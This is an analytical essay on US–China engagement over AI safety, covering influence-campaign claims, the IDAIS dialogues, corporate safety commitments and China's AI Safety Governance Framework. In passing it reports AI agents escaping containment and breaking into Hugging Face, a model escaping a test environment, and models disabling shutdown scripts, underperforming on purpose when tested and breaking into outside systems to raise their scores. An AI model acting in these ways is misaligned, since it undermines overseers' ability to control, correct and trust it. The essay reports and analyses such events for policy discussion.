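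None of the three channels leads to an AI safety group. Lyman comes closest with the Capitol panel, which he calls the culmination of the campaign, but he has no evidence that the network influenced Sanders's choice of guests. He also wrongly places Xue Lan's February 2025 interview with CGTN less than three months before the panel, when the gap was fourteen months. An alliance between the network and AI safety advocates would be odd, since many of those advocates support the chip controls that Tricontinental condemns, and Peoples Dispatch, another outlet in Singham's network, has attacked Anthropic's Claude models for their role in the war on Iran.

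### The covert accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives better evidence of a covert Chinese operation. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for short English comments in which they posed as Americans. They also asked for comic strips about a power grid's capacity auction, in which the grid operator pays power plants to guarantee future supply. Fake accounts then posted the material on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the users worked for a private Chinese company with provincial-level government clients.

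Most of the posts OpenAI found attracted little or no engagement, and it found no sign that they had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if Americans saw the opposition as foreign, so its finding that the operation failed is more credible than the same finding from a protest group. The posts were about household bills and did not warn that AI might escape human control.

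Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR "we haven't found much", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). He thinks Chinese state media care more about promoting China's own data centres.

Politicians and developers made claims that went beyond the evidence. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda, and House Republicans wrote to the White House and the FBI about it, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who is developing a huge data centre in Utah, blamed foreign influence for the opposition to it. He then admitted he had no evidence, and two Utah groups sued him for defamation, according to Gizmodo.

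Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute objected on practical grounds, writing that telling hundreds of millions of Americans that the Chinese Communist Party had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message". He is probably right about the politics, but the claim could still be true. The main reason to doubt it is that nobody has connected Chinese money or accounts to more than a small part of the opposition.

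### The claim that donors bought the fear of AI

In November 2025 David Sacks blamed Americans for public distrust of AI, writing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured it with $1 billion from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with its money. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a few donors. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

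A spokesperson for the foundation replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, and that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. The spokesperson defended the purpose of the grants but did not dispute their size. Sacks has a point about the number of groups, because counting hundreds of organisations with the same few donors overstates the number of independent voices.

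His evidence that the money changed public opinion was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. That comparison can't isolate the effect of donations, because the two countries also differ in press freedom and in how fast people's lives have recently improved. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donations had shaped public opinion, one would expect the public to share the donors' main fear.

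Sacks's theory is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the safety movement works for Beijing. Some of the people who shaped Joe Biden's chip controls had received money from Open Philanthropy, and Beijing wants those controls lifted more than almost anything else.

### Trump's posts and Beijing's reaction

On 31 August Trump posted that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards and poor’*. Two weeks later he extended the accusation to people who fear AI itself. Dario Amodei had published his first call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had echoed it. On the Monday, Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, whose members he called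 "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He said the conspiracy only helps China, according to Weiss (2026), *Trump: ‘Sick Conspiracy’ Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China*.

This made a town councillor worried about electricity prices part of the same conspiracy as Amodei, whose company needs data centres. Trump also claimed that Xi had just promised not to obstruct AI. Stan (2026) noted in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump did not say where Xi had made this promise. The day before, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published a warning that AI endangered national security.

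Asked about Amodei's essay on the same Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of three researchers the Global Times gathered to comment, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan reported.

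These reactions are weaker evidence against Trump's claim than they seem. Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China, and Chinese officials could have welcomed the first in private while condemning the second in public. His essay also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, which no Chinese spokesman could have left unanswered. Their response to a slowdown proposal that didn't involve chips would be a better test.

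### The industry's own campaign

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It is funded largely by Silicon Valley billionaires and supports candidates who favour building AI infrastructure. The non-profit Build American AI, whose director attacked the Capitol panel, is connected to the super PAC and does not have to name its donors.

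In spring 2026 the magazine Wired reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers. Rafael (2026), summarizing the investigation, describes a video that the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle posted on 1 April to her 1.4 million followers. Standing in front of an American flag, she argued for investment in American AI. The post was labelled as an advertisement but did not identify who had paid for it. The campaign also encouraged influencers to warn that Chinese AI threatened Americans' jobs, data and security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

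The Chinese operation that OpenAI found used fake American personas, which is worse than paying real Americans, but the industry's campaign probably reached far more people. On 31 August, the day of Trump's post, a group connected to Leading the Future also announced a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign to promote data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

Campaigners on every side quote large totals for their opponents' money, but the totals cover very different things.

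| Money | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Singham's gifts, according to Lyman | $278 million, 2017 to 2023 | All the work of six American non-profits, mostly before the data-centre protests |
| Foreign-tied foundations, according to Lyman | Over $2 billion | All their grants to American advocacy groups, including those on climate |
| Effective-altruist donors, according to Roytburg | Over $1 billion | Work to study or reduce existential risk from AI, including technical research |
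| Leading the Future, according to Rafael | $140 million by April 2026, including promises | Elections and the promotion of AI |

Only the smallest total is entirely for political persuasion about AI.

Some investors also have a consistency problem. Scott Alexander complained that Sacks opposes safety rules because they would help China, yet supports selling China Nvidia's chips. Sacks may have good reasons, but anyone who only wanted the AI industry to sell as much as possible would also hold both views. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on the day of the "hoax" posts, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and assured thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

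### Why a motive does not settle the argument

Hawks who want strict chip controls also say that safety rules help China, even though they don't sell chips. So that argument would still need an answer even if Sacks cared only about money. Amodei's arguments would also need an answer if money were his only motive. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that would bankrupt them, while Marc Andreessen had argued that big companies want rules to keep out smaller rivals. The same rule can hardly both bankrupt big companies and protect them from competition, and neither suspicion is evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

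A speaker's motive affects how much their word is worth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain rule would help China. An investor who would lose money under the rule might have a 95% chance of saying that it helps China if that is true and a 90% chance if it is false, so hearing it from him should raise the reader's estimate only to about 51%. An engineer with nothing at stake might have a 60% chance of saying it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so hearing it from her should raise the estimate to 75%. The investor's word is almost worthless as evidence, but that does not show he is wrong. If he also offers a calculation, the reader can check it as if the engineer had made it.

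A comic strip about capacity auction prices is equally accurate whether a resident of Ohio or a contractor in China draws it. Likewise, Chinese AI may threaten Americans' privacy even though Build American AI pays people to say so. But interested parties choose which true facts to publicise, and China Daily has little reason to mention the benefits a data centre brings to a town. Knowing who paid for a message can help readers look for what it leaves out.

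Knowing who paid for a message matters most when the number of people who hold an opinion is used as evidence. For example, a town council that reads a hundred angry comments about a data centre wants to know whether a hundred residents wrote them. Lyman argues that local debate works only when the public can see who is financing campaigns. By that standard, Strahle's followers should also have been able to see who paid for her video.

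## The case for engagement and what it has produced

Supporters of engagement have interests of their own. Brian Tse, who argued in Time magazine that China takes AI safety seriously, runs Concordia AI, which advises Chinese government bodies. Saad Siddiqui, first author of a study of promising topics for talks between the US and China, works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS. But outsiders can check many of their claims, because Chinese companies and officials have published a good deal on AI safety since the dialogues began. It is harder to tell how much of this they would have published without the dialogues.

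### Why supporters want to talk

Supporters of engagement mainly argue that an accident in one country could harm the other. Two incidents in 2026 made this risk less hypothetical. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that in August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a closed environment where a British government institute was testing it. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate its break-in because the more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

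Suppose each country's laboratories have a 2% chance a year of causing an accident that does serious damage in both countries. People in both countries then face a yearly risk of about 4%. Making American laboratories perfectly safe would cut the risk to 2%, and only safer Chinese laboratories could reduce it further. Yoshua Bengio made the same point without numbers after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the research group FAR.AI, quotes him as saying that "the leading countries in AI need to collaborate" to avoid catastrophe.

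The argument also covers misuse by criminals and terrorists. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite a warning that a cyberattack on China's factories could disrupt the world economy as badly as Covid did. They add that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models do. The argument does not cover harm that one government deliberately inflicts on the other, which is what hawks worry about most.

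A second argument is that advocates of safety rules in one country are stronger when they have visible allies in the other. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse disputes the idea that America needn't care about safety because China doesn't. Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, after Washington declared a race for dominance, that Chinese advocates of guardrails face the same argument about America. If each group can point to serious safety work in the other country, its opponents can no longer use that argument. But this could fail, because Americans who meet Chinese scientists may lose influence in Washington, as the attacks on the Capitol panel suggest.

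Supporters also think that contacts must exist before a crisis. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory attacked American hospitals, officials in Washington might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident. They would need to know whom to call and whether to believe the explanation, and such relationships take years to build. Brookings and Tsinghua University began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, and MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping to prepare the official Geneva talks of 2024. But contacts help only if the other side answers, and Beijing did not answer the phone during the 2023 balloon incident.

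### Where American and Chinese documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects worth discussing by comparing what each country tells its own people. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, official standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because governments write those for foreign audiences. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or the kind of rule they concerned. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their own disagreements by discussion.

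Documents from both countries showed strong agreement that users should know what kind of system they are dealing with and that it should work reliably. They also favoured consulting outside experts and using AI to improve safety, for instance by detecting cyberattacks. Agreement was only moderate on testing, outside audits, registration of models and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy, legal liability and limits on data or compute.

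American documents treated help from AI models with chemical or biological weapons as a threat to national security. A Chinese state think tank also tested models for hazardous chemicals, but it filed them under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. A 2024 Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped them. The fear that models might copy themselves or evade human control appeared in some Chinese documents, but far more often in American ones. So the two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality, which matters least to people who fear catastrophe.

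Siddiqui and colleagues suggest dividing the subjects among several groups. Governments would discuss tests for national-security dangers and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies would handle reliability and commercial safety, companies would work on labelling AI-generated content, and scientists and lawyers in track 2 talks would explore newer ideas, such as rules that apply above a certain amount of compute.

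The study's American evidence soon became outdated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, the most important of which was Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. The study also acknowledges that a subject on which both countries agree may not be the most valuable one to discuss. But it is a useful record of how little Chinese documents said about loss of control in the spring of 2024, when IDAIS had met only twice.

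### The organisers' rules

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published advice for people who run safety dialogues. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) drew partly on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

They recommend inviting technical experts who don't officially represent their governments but are well connected to the institutions they hope to influence. They would include both hawks and doves, so that nobody could dismiss the group as friends of China. They would also invite people from other countries, to make the event look less like a contest between two countries. This is hard because nearly all the other leading countries in AI research are American allies, and their scientists could make a Chinese guest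 feel outnumbered.

Guest and colleagues base their warning about funding on the Pugwash conferences, which lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. They want funders who are not strongly associated with a political party or with a hard or soft line on the other country.

The authors would keep military uses of AI, technical details and general relations between the two countries off the agenda. Discussing military uses encourages participants to think about winning. Technical details could help a rival build better models, so the authors prefer conceptual discussion and guests who can be trusted to keep to it. They would avoid general relations partly because officials might accuse the scientists of conducting foreign policy without permission. Participants may repeat what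 they hear but not who said it. Organisers may keep some names from the public, though not from governments. The authors admit that confidentiality makes participants less accountable.

As written, these rules address several of the critics' complaints and a risk that few of them have raised. Guest and colleagues warn that hearing about catastrophic AI may make people keener to build it, and say they have seen this happen. They ask chairs to keep bringing the discussion back to the danger.

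IDAIS has followed some of this advice by inviting mostly scientists, taking no money from AI companies and publishing joint statements. But the guide recommends neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, and IDAIS has met twice in China, once with the Beijing Academy of AI as a partner. The meetings with senior Chinese officials also go further than a discussion among private experts. The Capitol panel broke most of these rules, though it was never meant to be a private seminar. A partisan senator hosted it, every speaker supported cooperation, and nobody could speak off the record. Even a dialogue that kept all the rules would rely on trust, because no outsider could check whether a participant had privately revealed something.

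### Red lines and company promises

The red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024 have not become law anywhere, but some of the language has been used elsewhere. When CnAISDA appeared in Paris in February 2025, it circulated a document calling for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warnings about AI systems that might endanger humanity. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had all signed IDAIS statements, helped to build CnAISDA.

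Singer and colleagues give the most detailed account of how engagement led to CnAISDA. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI since the late 2010s, well before the dialogues, but the idea for this kind of institution clearly came from abroad. At Bletchley in 2023, Chinese experts saw Britain and the United States announce their safety institutes. In June 2024, Max Tegmark's comments at a Beijing conference prompted several Chinese panellists to say that they would like one too. So far, though, CnAISDA mainly talks to foreigners, so the clearest result of engagement has been another body for engagement.

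Some Chinese companies also made safety commitments after their executives had engaged with IDAIS. Zhipu's chief executive signed the IDAIS red lines in March 2024, and in May the company signed the voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit, under which companies promise to publish the thresholds at which they would act on a risk. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, was among the executives who met the scientists in Beijing, and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025, as did another Chinese company, MiniMax. The sequence suggests some influence, although companies looking for foreign customers also have commercial reasons to sign.

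In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance released its own version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see this as the best way for safety ideas to spread, because governments and companies adopt foreign ideas that suit their interests, in their own form and without a treaty. But if ideas spread so easily, some would have reached China through published texts even without meetings.

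Chinese companies have a poor record of keeping these promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that, as of 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the Chinese commitments in July 2025. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column mainly about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a published safety report.

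Thorbecke thinks this is changing. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese company. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

These steps came within weeks of one another in late 2026, long after the first dialogues, so a recent cause is more likely. Models had become much better at hacking, and Chinese officials had announced plans for an AI law. Thorbecke also credits the debate abroad. Engagement may have helped by familiarising Chinese companies with this kind of test, but nobody has shown that it persuaded any of them to run one.

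The red line on self-improvement has fared worse. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post by Jacques Thibodeau on the forum LessWrong. Zhipu's chief executive signed a statement against AI that improves itself autonomously. The plan may not break the letter of that statement, since humans could still supervise the training, but it is a surprising goal for the company. American companies, whose staff have also signed IDAIS statements, are similarly using AI to build its successors.

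### Papers and tests

Tse wrote in 2025 that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. The figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody in China works on the subject, though it doesn't measure quality and a small field can double easily.

Singer and colleagues date the increase to 2023 or earlier. By then Chinese scientists had published surveys of methods for keeping AI in line with human intentions and had developed tests for whether a model would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Much of this work builds on openly published Western research. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI safety institute, for the evaluations of extreme risks it published with Concordia AI in July 2025. Publication probably did more than dialogue here, though Concordia's part in the project came directly from people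 who work across both communities.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. It judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It was more worried about hacking. Its tests of 15 Chinese coding models found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It also said that Chinese tests mostly check whether models comply with Chinese laws and values, while foreign tests put more weight on extreme risks.

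### The official framework

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI in each version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, has issued a version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The table is based on The Straits Times for the first two versions and on the text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for the third.

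| Version | What it contains on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively; reported cases of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities and breaking out of tests |

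The first version appeared six months after the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, and both it and the meeting's statement mention AI that copies itself and seeks power. This overlap is the best sign that the dialogues influenced official wording. But the same ideas appeared in many Western papers, and in 2021 a Chinese government committee had already called for permanent human control of AI.

The third version has a more obvious source. TC260 describes reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. Western laboratories and testers have been publishing incidents of this kind. In *AI safety governance, upgraded again* (2026), an interview on a Chinese-language news site, the Beijing law professor Wen Yuheng attributed the changes to the arrival of agents that carry out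 tasks instead of just answering questions. Geopolitechs also offers a bureaucratic explanation in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, arguing that the internet regulator uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

The framework is guidance, not law, though Wen expects regulators to judge companies by it, which gives it some force. But TC260 calls innovation the first priority, and it lists export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. An American negotiator who proposed the framework as common ground would have to deal with that clause.

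The internet regulator and other agencies went a little further in May 2026 with guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, these require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and leave the final decision to the user.

A Chinese white paper on arms control from November 2025 seems to owe its warning about AI and dual-use chemicals partly to a workshop on that subject, which China had recently helped to host with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Concordia AI notes that the paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI, and suspects that the warning was partly meant to publicise the workshop. The result was narrow, and it came from work with a treaty organisation, not from a dialogue with Western scientists.

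### The *Qiushi* essay and the sceptics

A few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI might develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Thibodeau also notes that the essay did not call for a slowdown and may express only the journal's view. The timing would have suited a government that wanted to look responsible at a summit.

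The essay's ideas could have come from many places. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published a long warning that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and controlling advanced AI. Four days later the Chinese news site Guancha ran a detailed account of it, *OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm* (2026). By then, leaders of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself. The essayist could therefore have learned about the danger from the Chinese press, without hearing about it from a scientist who had attended the dialogue in Venice. The dialogues may plausibly have made the subject more respectable beforehand, but that is almost impossible to measure.

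Sceptics say that China talks about AI safety but does not enforce it. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that CnAISDA and the wider Chinese safety community had taken little substantive action against global dangers. Tse's own evidence partly supports the sceptics. He reported that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, and that they require safety assessments before a generative AI service is released. But those assessments concentrate on politically sensitive content. The state can clearly enforce AI rules when it wants to, but there is no known case of it stopping a model because the model might escape control.

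Experts have also gone much further than politicians. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, an event run by China's internet regulator, proposed a UN-centred system that could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the release of models. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work, with about 40 Chinese and foreign contributors, so the proposal is a product of engagement. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI. Thorbecke was similarly disappointed by the Shenzhen summit, where she considered the agreement on human involvement in major military action the lowest possible bar.

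China's planned AI law will be a better test of what engagement has produced than another statement. In 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited warnings from leading AI scientists in proposing that the State Council be able to suspend the development of AI that could threaten human survival. Chinese legislators did not see a general AI law as urgent at the time. A year later, officials promised legislation covering AI systems from development to retirement, but they have not said whether it will include such a power.
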